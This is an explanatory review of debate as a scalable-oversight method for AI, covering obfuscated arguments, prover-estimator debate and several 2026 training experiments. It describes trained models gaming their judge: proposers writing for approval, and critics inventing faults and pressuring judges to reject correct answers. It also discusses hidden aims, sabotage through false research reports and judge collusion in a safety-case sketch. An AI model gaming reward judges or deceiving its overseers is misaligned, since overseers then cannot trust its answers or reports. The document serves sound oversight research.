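Real debaters have limited computing power, and a dishonest one can exploit this. In an obfuscated argument, both debaters know that the conclusion is false, but neither can find the faulty step. The problem appeared in the physics debates at OpenAI, and Barnes and Christiano illustrate it with RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes that nobody is known to have found.

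The dishonest side claims that RSA-2048 has no smaller prime factors. It splits this into two claims, that there is no such factor below some number X and that there is none above it. The honest side can run a quick test showing that RSA-2048 is not prime, so it knows that at least one of the two claims is false, but it can't tell which. If it could always tell, it could find a factor by halving the range about a thousand times, and finding one is believed to be out of reach.

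The honest side can present its own test and a proof that the test works. The dishonest side then replies that this proof contains an error, though it can't say where. The judge now has two long arguments and two debaters making the same complaint. Any step the judge checks in the honest argument will be correct, but so will almost any step in the dishonest one.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat a debate, because the honest side might persuade the judge that an error in the proof would be much easier to find than a factor. But they believe they could build obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they had studied, and those were harder to tell apart from honest ones.

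Their method starts with the answer the debater has to defend. The debater picks a related claim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. It argues that this claim is true and supports the answer, then repeats the process for the new claim. Eventually it is either defending a true claim or has collected enough false premises to support almost anything.

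A judge can't identify such an argument by its length alone, because honest arguments are long too. Two honest argument trees for the physics questions had around 20 to 30 claims before they were half finished, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim to favour the honest side. If an argument has 60 necessary steps, each independently 99% likely to be right, there is only a 55% chance that the whole argument is right.

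Debaters who don't know where a flaw is are unlikely to find it by checking at random. If an argument splits ten ways at each of six levels, it ends in a million small claims, and a debater who chooses branches at random has a one-in-a-million chance of finding a single false one. Barnes and Christiano conclude that debate can verify only what the debaters could have checked with their own computing power. This is a serious restriction, because experts often have good reason to be confident in something they could not prove to a layperson step by step.

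### Writing out the whole argument

One way to prevent obfuscation is to require a complete argument in which a person could check every step. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) proves that this works for debaters with limited computing power. The method is "doubly efficient" because the honest side does little more work than it would take to solve the problem, and the judge does far less.

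In the simplest version, Alice writes out every step of her reasoning. Bob names one step he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. Bob may have to read everything, but no single step is too hard for him. The number of questions a human judge has to answer does not grow with the length of the argument.

A second version allows for people giving different answers to the same question:

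1. At each step that calls for a human judgment, Alice states the probability that a person would say yes.
2. Alice and Bob each supply a random number, and the two numbers together settle the step's answer according to that probability. Neither side can rig the result alone.
3. If Bob thinks that Alice's probability is wrong, he stops the debate.
4. The judge puts the disputed question to human raters. Alice wins if the share who say yes is close to her figure, and otherwise Bob wins.
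5. If Bob never stops the debate, the answer at the last step stands.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice leaves out one study and says three quarters of people would agree that its method is clearly flawed. If Bob objects, the raters have to assess only that study, not the whole review.

This version requires that small errors not change the final answer too much. If every probability is off by at most one percentage point, the chance of a final yes may change by at most K points. The number of human judgments needed grows with K² but not with the length of the argument. With the constants printed in the protocol, the judge would need about 20 million samples even when K is 1. The computer-checked version of the proof uses different constants, but the theorem describes only how the number grows and doesn't guarantee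 that it is small.

The bigger drawback is having to write out the complete argument. In later work, Brown-Cohen and Irving point out that a coding model would have to document how and why every part of its program works, in enough detail to answer every plausible criticism in advance. The protocol doesn't help when a model has knowledge it can't fully explain.

### Giving every part a probability

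In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) avoid the need for a complete argument by giving the two debaters different jobs. Alice, the prover, breaks the problem into parts. Bob, the estimator, only has to say how likely each part is to be true; he doesn't have to find the flaw.

1. Alice gives her answer, and Bob gives a probability for the claim in question.
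2. Alice splits the claim into a few smaller ones.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the smaller claims.
4. Alice picks one of them to examine next and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
5. They repeat the process for a fixed number of rounds, and a person then judges the last claim directly.

Each round's score compares Bob's probability for the current claim with what his probabilities for its parts imply. Alice gains if the two differ in the direction she predicted and loses if they differ in the other. The final round uses the human judgment instead. Rewards grow from round to round, so an honest Alice who catches Bob late can recover her earlier losses.

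Suppose that Alice's claim is false because one of its ten parts is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each part a 90% chance of being true. Alice picks one part and says that 90% is too low, and a person judges whether that part is true. She gains 0.1 if it is, which happens nine times out of ten, and loses 0.9 if it isn't. Bob has therefore kept her average gain at zero without finding the false part.

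A dishonest Bob can try the same thing against a true claim. If all ten parts are true and the conclusion needs every one of them, he can insist that one part is false and again give each a 90% chance. He is then completely wrong about the conclusion but off by only 0.1 on each part, which leaves Alice little to catch. To limit this, the protocol requires stability. If each part's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, then

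probability that the conclusion is wrong ≤ ρ × ε

where ρ (rho) measures how fragile the argument is. When ten parts must all be true, ρ is 10. Brown-Cohen and colleagues contrast this with a claim that most studies support a drug. If two thirds of the studies do, ρ is only 4, because many would have to be wrong to reverse the majority.

The number of debates needed before training gets a useful signal grows roughly as ρ to the power of the number of rounds. With six rounds, that is about 4,000 debates for the majority argument and a million for the one with ten necessary parts. The rules set a maximum ρ in advance, so an honest Alice can lose if her only argument is more fragile than that allows. The protocol is designed to reject such arguments because it can't distinguish the true ones from the false ones.

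This is a problem for mathematics and logic, where one wrong step can invalidate a proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest asking for computer-checked proofs of mathematical claims and keeping this kind of debate for conclusions that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. Beth Barnes, who had led the physics debates, commented on the announcement, *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025). She didn't think the protocol solved her original examples, though she said her honest debaters might have done better with more independent lines of evidence.

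The guarantee also requires Alice to know the answer to every part she puts forward, and Bob to know about as much as she does. Irving confirmed in the same discussion that the guarantee fails if Alice is a much stronger model. He also told a reader that a systematic bias in the judge could spoil the result even if someone checked every branch of the argument.

The proof also shows only that a good strategy for Bob exists. Its method for constructing one requires the true answers, so nobody could run it in practice. The proof's estimate of Bob's work includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of parts in each round. With ten parts, that factor is about a billion, so Bob's effort is comparable to Alice's only when there are very few parts.

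The main theorem originally contained an error in the definition of stability. Three new co-authors found and corrected it in the July 2026 version described here. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) has since given a simpler protocol for the same class of stable problems, with a guarantee that holds in the worst case, not just on average.

In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object that debate assumes two equally able models, one of them truthful. They show that a single untrusted model is enough if the final answer stays the same when a small share of the human judgments behind it change. For example, if a liar would have to falsify at least 1% of those judgments to change the answer, checking 300 at random would catch at least one false judgment about 95% of the time. The full protocols also have to establish that the model asked the right questions. No such method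 can work for every problem, because some answers depend on every judgment being right.

### How little the judge has to read

The halving example keeps the judge's calculation short, but the judge also has to read the debate. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures this reading as debate query complexity, the smallest number of bits (yes-or-no symbols) that a judge must read from the question and the transcript to be sure of the right verdict.

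Their method treats a computation as a network of simple gates, each of which combines two bits into one. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob gives the number of one that he says is wrong. The judge reads Bob's number, the output Alice gave for that gate and its two inputs. For a network of *s* gates, this takes at most

log₂(s) + 3 bits

With about a million gates, the judge reads 23 bits, less than three characters of ordinary text. The researchers extend the argument to essentially all the problems covered by the 2018 theorem and show that the number of bits the judge reads grows only with the logarithm of the question's length.

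If the answer to a million-bit question depends on the whole question, a judge needs to read at least about 20 bits. Theoretical estimates also put the number at around 20, however complex the problem is, but this is closer to a minimum than a guarantee. For a network with a trillion gates, the formula gives 43 bits, which is still very few.

But these numbers don't translate into reading time for a person, who can check a gate from three bits and a table of rules but can't assess a claim in English from three of its letters. Alice also has to write out the whole computation, and the proof again assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. The researchers list as open questions whether the saving holds when the debaters' computing power is limited and whether debates between language models show a similar saving.

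### Why the experiments do not test the theorems

The rules of Kenton and colleagues' three-round debates did not require the debaters to settle on one point of disagreement, split it and drop the rest. In the ledger example, halving the dispute three times would still leave 131,072 transactions. Three rounds could be enough if each split the dispute into about 100 parts, but the debaters were not splitting it at all.

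The 2018 proposal is much stricter. In its holiday example, Alice loses if she drops Alaska and suggests Hawaii instead, because changing the argument counts as admitting defeat. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that a judge in a free-text debate may be able to decide only when one side has positively proved its case, which loses some of the original design's power.

In theory, each round of debate makes the judge's task smaller, but a round of free-form debate mostly adds length to the transcript. This may explain why extra rounds made no difference in the experiments with model judges.

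The questions often fail to meet the conditions too. A dispute about an unfamiliar fact may split only into further facts that the judge doesn't know. The logic puzzles fit better because each inference is easy to check against the premises, but the judge often failed to use a correct objection, so it was unreliable at the last step. The closest match to the theory is in the experiments of Elasky and colleagues, in which a critic named an input on which a program would fail. That single objection reduced a long program to one case that the judge could trace.

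A null result therefore neither refutes nor supports the theorems, which apply only when their conditions hold. A positive result from the same format wouldn't support them either, because a judge can become more accurate by deferring to a better-informed critic, without any narrowing of the dispute. The experiments also reveal little about obfuscated arguments. In the discussion with Barnes, Irving said that experiments since the 2018 paper had been too underpowered to detect the problem.

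A direct test would use a task with known steps, such as running a program, and rules that force the debaters to narrow their dispute. The experimenters could then measure separately how often the honest side chose a stretch of steps that contained the error and how often the judge got the last step right. If both rates were high but the verdicts were still poor, something would be wrong with the protocol or its implementation. A low rate on either measure would show which condition had failed.

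In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train models on prover-estimator debate. They used small Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and questions about long stories, and had stronger models judge the final claims. The training didn't work. The smallest estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover hardly changed. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the estimator gave nearly all the smaller claims a probability close to 50%, and those claims had little to do with the ones they were meant to support.

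Guan and Hou say this doesn't refute the theory. They blame a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and what models learn from them, and argue the models' size isn't the only cause. The experiment can't really separate the effect of this mismatch from the effect of size, because a prover that can't split a claim sensibly gives the estimator little to learn from. The debates were also too shallow for obfuscation to arise, so the protocol's main purpose remains untested.

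## Training models against a weaker judge

Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to train models, but most experiments so far have used untrained debaters and measured how often the judge was right. Kenton and colleagues point out that the theory guarantees accurate supervision only once the debaters have trained on the judge's verdicts until their strategies stop changing, so the verdicts of untrained debates are only a proxy. The judge's accuracy before training is an unreliable guide to whether the trained model will give better answers, which is what a developer wants, and it can overstate or understate the improvement.

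### How verdicts change a model's answers

Reinforcement learning makes highly rewarded answers more likely. Suppose the reward is a judge's approval. The judge approves a share *a* of correct answers and a share *b* of wrong ones, and the model is right with probability *p*. The model's average reward is

reward = b + (a − b)p

The difference a − b is Youden's J, the measure of signal quality used earlier for critics. As long as it is positive, a model that is right more often gets more reward on average, even if most verdicts are wrong. For example, if a judge approves 30% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, and the model is right 90% of the time, only 36% of the verdicts are right. But the model can learn from these verdicts because a correct answer is three times as likely to be approved as a wrong one.

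A judge that looks much better can still be worse to train against. Suppose the judge approves 90% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones, and the model is right 60% of the time. Then 78% of the verdicts are right, and the average reward, which is the share of answers approved, is 0.70. Raising the model's accuracy to 70% would raise the reward to 0.75. Making its wrong answers more convincing, so that the judge approves 60% of them, would raise the reward to 0.78 without any gain in accuracy. Wang observed this behavior, called judge hacking, in small models that trained without an opponent. A critic should keep the approval rate for wrong answers low by exposing their errors, but it can also lower the rate for correct answers by persuading the judge to reject them.

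An earlier experiment could not show whether training improves the debaters' answers. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained debaters on questions about stories that the judge could not read. They also assigned each debater its answer, so training could change how well a model argued but not which answer it chose.

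### Competition mathematics at Google DeepMind

In August 2026 a Google DeepMind team published *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model's verdicts supply the reward.) The team trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on problems like those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that the team did not train. It saw everything except the debaters' private reasoning.

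A debate in training went as follows:

1. Alice, the proposer, reasons in private and then writes a solution with a final answer.
2. Bob, the critic, is the same model with a different prompt. He reads Alice's solution and writes a short critique.
3. The judge reads the problem, the solution and the critique, and decides whether Alice's final answer is correct. It does this eight times.
4. Alice's reward is the share of the eight votes in her favour, and Bob gets the rest. If six votes go to Alice, she gets 0.75 and Bob gets 0.25.

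Both rewards then update the one model that plays both parts. During debate training, the team used the true answers only to measure progress. For comparison, they also trained the model without Bob, using only the judge's opinion of the solution as the reward. In another comparison, they used the true answers as the reward, which shows roughly how much the model could have learned from a perfect judge.

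| Source of the reward | Training runs | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 3 | 72.6% |
| Judge, with critic | 4 | 74.7% |
| True answers | 1 | 77.3% |

The share of the gap that debate recovered is its gain over the judge alone, divided by the gain from true answers. With the unrounded scores, that is

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 45%

The estimate is imprecise. The paper's error bounds imply a lead for debate of about 0.7 to 3.5 points and a recovered share of roughly 15% to 75%. Even these ranges are too narrow, because the team calculated the bounds as if repeated attempts at the same problem were independent.

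Without Bob, Alice's accuracy fell after its peak while the judge's approval kept rising, but with Bob, her accuracy levelled off near its peak. This difference matters more than the peaks themselves, because a developer who has no answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and so can't stop training at the right moment. Comparing the two methods at their peaks therefore understates the practical advantage of debate.

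The judge's verdicts show the same pattern. Their Matthews correlation coefficient with the truth (1 for a perfect match, 0 for no relationship) declined steadily without a critic and stayed stable for much longer with one. Without Bob, Alice learned to write for the judge's approval, and the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The judge kept working through the solution step by step when Bob took part.

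Judge hacking also carried over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill did. When the reward came from true answers, the model earned much more on its training problems than on new ones, but the difference was far smaller when the reward came from the judge. The team attributes this to the judge having much the same weaknesses on every problem, whereas a mathematical technique works only on some. If so, a few problems on which the judge is easy to fool could spoil training on all the others.

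### What the critic learned

Bob's usual prompt instructed him to be an honest broker who confirms correct solutions. He often did so early in training, but later he rarely conceded and behaved the same way as a Bob prompted to argue against every solution. Training rewarded him only for votes against Alice, and that reward overrode the instruction. A prompt that allows a critic to agree, as with the cooperative critics that Elasky and colleagues tested, will probably not keep it agreeable once training rewards it for objecting.

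Training also overcame instructions to mislead. Alice gave wrong answers at first when the team told her to, but she later reached about the same peak accuracy as before. The team calls this a relatively mild test, since a model that had acquired a hidden aim during its own training might not lose it as easily.

In a post about *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the researchers compare Bob to a defence lawyer who argues as hard as he can whatever the facts. They would keep only Alice's first answer after deployment, so they accept that Bob may lie if this improves her answers. They were less happy with his arguments, which mixed real objections with superficial attempts to pressure the judge.

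A side experiment suggests that the judge was part of the problem. The team froze Alice and trained Bob with the true answers. When they rewarded Bob for classifying Alice's solutions, he learned to do it fairly accurately. When they rewarded him for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict, he improved only slowly, perhaps because his arguments rarely changed the judge's verdicts or because those verdicts were too noisy to learn from.

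### Word limits and an extra round

Debate did not work until the team restricted Bob. In early runs without a limit, his critiques grew longer and longer, their length swayed the judge, and he soon won on almost every problem. Alice's accuracy then collapsed. In the formula, *a* and *b* had both fallen close to zero, so a correct answer earned hardly more than a wrong one.

The team therefore set limits of 50, 100 or 150 words and deducted reward for going over. All three limits kept training stable, though at 150 words Bob became more aggressive and sometimes dominated. But even 150 words may not be enough to explain a subtle error. The researchers think debate training with current models leads to judge hacking unless something restrains the players.

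Another experiment weakened the judge, Flash Lite, by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words. This judge was much easier to mislead, and Bob began to invent faults. When Alice could answer him before the verdict, the judge became more reliable and Alice's accuracy rose nearly to its level in the main experiment. The extra round had made no difference with the standard judge, so it seems to have replaced some of the checking that the weakened judge could no longer do.

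Rebuttals had changed few verdicts in the untrained debates of *When does debate help a weak judge?*, but the results with the weakened judge suggest that they can still be useful in training. The extra rebuttal round improved Alice's first answer but not the debate as a whole, because her rebuttals also relied on pressure.

### A critic that misled the judge

Another team ran a similar experiment in 2026 and got a less reassuring result. Their debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B, and the judge was the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. They used the harder problems from MATH, an older set of competition questions. The proposer's accuracy rose throughout training. It ended higher when the proposer was trained with debate than when it was trained on the judge's approval alone, but lower than when it was trained on the true answers.

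Meanwhile, in the longer version of the debate, where each debater gave two speeches, the judge's agreement with the truth fell sharply after about 50 training steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution forcefully, whether or not it had found a mistake, and this persuaded the judge. The same decline happened more slowly when the judge was a copy of the debaters' own model.

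The proposer kept improving in this run, even though the run looked like a failure from the verdicts alone. As long as a correct solution was somewhat more likely than an incorrect one to survive the critic's attack, giving one was the proposer's best chance. But the improvement can't continue indefinitely if the critic keeps getting more persuasive, and the DeepMind runs without word limits show how it can end.

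The evidence for the improvement is weak. The published results come from a single random seed, and the team spent more effort on the debate prompts than on the baseline prompts. They regard the results as preliminary but encouraging.

### Selecting answers instead of training

Training runs are expensive and hard to interpret, so in 2026 the research group Arcadia Alignment imitated training by selection. They used best-of-N, which keeps the highest-scoring of several outputs. If a pool contains N outputs ranked from worst (1) to best (N), and *n* draws are made with replacement, the output with rank *r* wins with probability

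(r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ

With ten draws from a pool of 50, the top output is selected about 18% of the time, compared with 2% for a single draw. Raising the number of draws, *n*, for only the proposer or only the critic shows what happens when just one of them gets better at winning.

For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. That took about 52,500 model calls and cost roughly $500 per question. A weaker open model, Qwen3.6-35B, estimated the probability that each solution was correct. To imitate a trained critic, the researchers gave more weight to the critiques that lowered this estimate most. They then selected the solutions that did best against those critiques and checked how many were right.

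The main experiment used 28 questions: programming problems, grid puzzles from the first version of ARC-AGI, and proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The researchers chose questions that Sonnet got right in at most 60% of attempts.

Selecting by the judge's opinion alone raised accuracy on the grid puzzles by 20 percentage points, but on the programming problems it lowered accuracy while the judge's approval rose. Adding an ordinary critic reduced this judge hacking on both programs and proofs. Also adding a rebuttal helped on programs and puzzles but hurt results on Lean proofs. Letting Sonnet think longer instead of holding a debate did not match debate's gains on programs and puzzles, but it worked better than debate on Lean proofs.

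Optimising the critic made no clear difference on any of the three. The samples were too small to detect a modest effect, so the researchers don't conclude that a better critic is useless. A follow-up analysis posted with the results suggests one reason. Averaging the judge's score over many ordinary critiques helped a lot, while choosing the most damaging critique added little, except on programs when there was also a rebuttal. Several independent critiques may therefore have provided most of the benefit expected from a single damaging one.

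A critique can correctly persuade the judge that a solution is wrong even when the critique's own calculation is wrong, as one published example shows. The problem concerns a random walk on a tree, and the proposer's formula was incorrect. A weak critique tested a small case, in which a walker starts between two points and moves at random until it has visited both. It gave the average number of moves as 6, matching the formula, and the judge gave the solution a 59% chance of being correct. A stronger critique gave the average as 4, and the judge's estimate fell to zero. The researchers present this as a successful counterexample, but the true average is 5. (The walker needs one move to reach the first point, one to return and three more on average to reach the other.)

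In theory, too, the critic doesn't have to be an opponent. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) models debaters who don't know the judge's standard and have to infer it from verdicts. The paper proves that on some problems, opposed debaters can never learn the right answers, while cooperating debaters learn them after a fixed number of mistakes. Cooperating debaters can choose the arguments whose verdicts teach them the most, whereas opposed debaters choose the arguments most likely to win. The proof doesn't show how common such problems are.

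### Why the results differ

Both training experiments show that a critic can improve the proposer's answers, but their results differ on whether the judge stays reliable. Carro and colleagues, summing up this work, call debate promising for training but say that preventing judge exploitation is an open challenge.

The team that used Qwen blamed two features of their rules: the critic gains only when the judge rejects the solution, and it speaks last. But DeepMind's main experiment also had both features and its judge remained reliable, so they can't be the whole explanation.

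Word limits are the best-supported cause. DeepMind's critics could write at most 150 words, while the Qwen critics could write up to 768 tokens, or several hundred words. The closest thing to a controlled test is DeepMind's early runs, in which the critic dominated when it had no word limit.

The judge's ability probably mattered as well. Both teams found that a weaker judge gave way sooner, and Llama 3.1 8B was a weak judge even by the standards of these experiments. (This fits Wang's finding that a judge's own quality predicts hacking better than its lead over the model.)

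*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* points instead to saturation. Qwen3-30B could already solve most of the MATH problems, and the DeepMind team thinks this is why the other researchers had to weaken it by cutting its reasoning short. Saturation makes improvement hard to see, and it may also encourage a critic to mislead. If 95% of solutions are correct, an honest critic can win only 5% of debates, and can win more only by getting the judge to reject correct solutions. On DeepMind's harder problems, at least a quarter of Alice's answers were wrong even at her best, so a critic could win more debates by finding real mistakes.

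The results also conflict on whether the critic needs training. Arcadia Alignment saw no clear benefit from optimising the critic, but in DeepMind's preliminary runs a frozen critic was no better than none. Arcadia used best-of-N, which only chooses among outputs that a model already produces. Over a long training run, a proposer can learn what a fixed critic always misses, as well as tricks that work across questions. Arcadia's method can't detect those tricks because it selects solutions one question at a time. Arcadia's judge, unlike DeepMind's, also had to give its verdict in a single word.

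For scalable oversight, the biggest limitation of the DeepMind experiment is the small capability gap. Flash Lite, the judge, solved 66.7% of the new problems by itself, and the model in training began slightly below that. At its peak, the model was only 8 points ahead, a little less than the narrowest gap among the pairs that Elasky and colleagues tested. Debate kept the judge useful as the model overtook it, but the experiment doesn't show what would happen if the model started far ahead. The results with the weakened judge give some indication, but that judge lacked time to reason rather than knowledge.

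As in Elasky and colleagues' mathematics tests, a valid objection to one step did not show whether the final answer was right, so the judge might still have to solve the problem to find out. Debate might work better on tasks where exposing one error is enough to decide the answer, or worse on tasks such as research planning, where no fact can decide it.

### What a safety case assumes of the judge

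A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular use. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outline one for a somewhat superhuman AI that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. Their argument has four parts:

1. Training has taught the model to play the debate game about as well as it can be played.
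2. A model that plays the game well gives wrong answers in at most a small share of cases.
3. The share stays small in use, because the developers keep training the model on debates about its work.
4. The setting can tolerate that many errors. The research model works in a data centre with no outside connection, which the developers reset regularly.

The second part depends on the judge. In the sketch, a model imitates human judges, since people couldn't judge every debate in training. Buhl and colleagues' argument requires that the human judges make few systematic errors and that the model add few of its own. Random errors worry them less because they expect these to average out over training. They also have to rule out that the judge model deliberately misrepresents human opinion, perhaps in collusion with the model it is judging.

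They suggest testing human judges in trial debates on subjects with known answers, such as mathematics. They concede that success there may not carry over to questions whose answers aren't known, and that nobody knows how many systematic errors would be too many.

The training experiments make this assumption harder to check. A judge's error rate depends on what the debaters write, and training pushes them towards arguments the judge gets wrong. A judge that made few systematic errors in debates between untrained models could make many more after the debaters have trained against it for a thousand steps. The trial debates would therefore have to use debaters already trained to persuade that judge.

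Lechner and colleagues add a reason to worry about even a few errors. In ordinary online learning, where the learner is shown the true answer after each guess, 100 false answers cause not much more than 100 extra mistakes. When the learner gets only verdicts on debates, each false verdict causes several mistakes on some problems. If learning such a problem from a perfect judge takes ten mistakes, 100 false verdicts could lead to on the order of 1,000. This is consistent with the claim that random errors average out, because the result allows for false verdicts that fall wherever they do the most harm. A model that has learned the judge's weaknesses can cause such errors.

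Besides a good judge, the sketch requires that the models not hold back winning arguments to keep training from reinforcing them, and that the debate not reward obfuscated arguments. Buhl and colleagues rely on prover-estimator debate to meet the second condition, but Guan and Hou tried to teach it to small models and failed. DeepMind's single critique of a whole solution is a much simpler game, so its success doesn't show that models can learn prover-estimator debate.

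Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone could make a strong safety case of this kind today, and they expect good human judgment to be one of the hardest parts to secure. One remedy in their sketch is to let debaters block the kinds of claim that people are known to misjudge. UK AISI, the government institute where most of them work, also treats systematic human error as a weak point of debate in its 2025 post *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, and looks for protocols that would reduce the damage.
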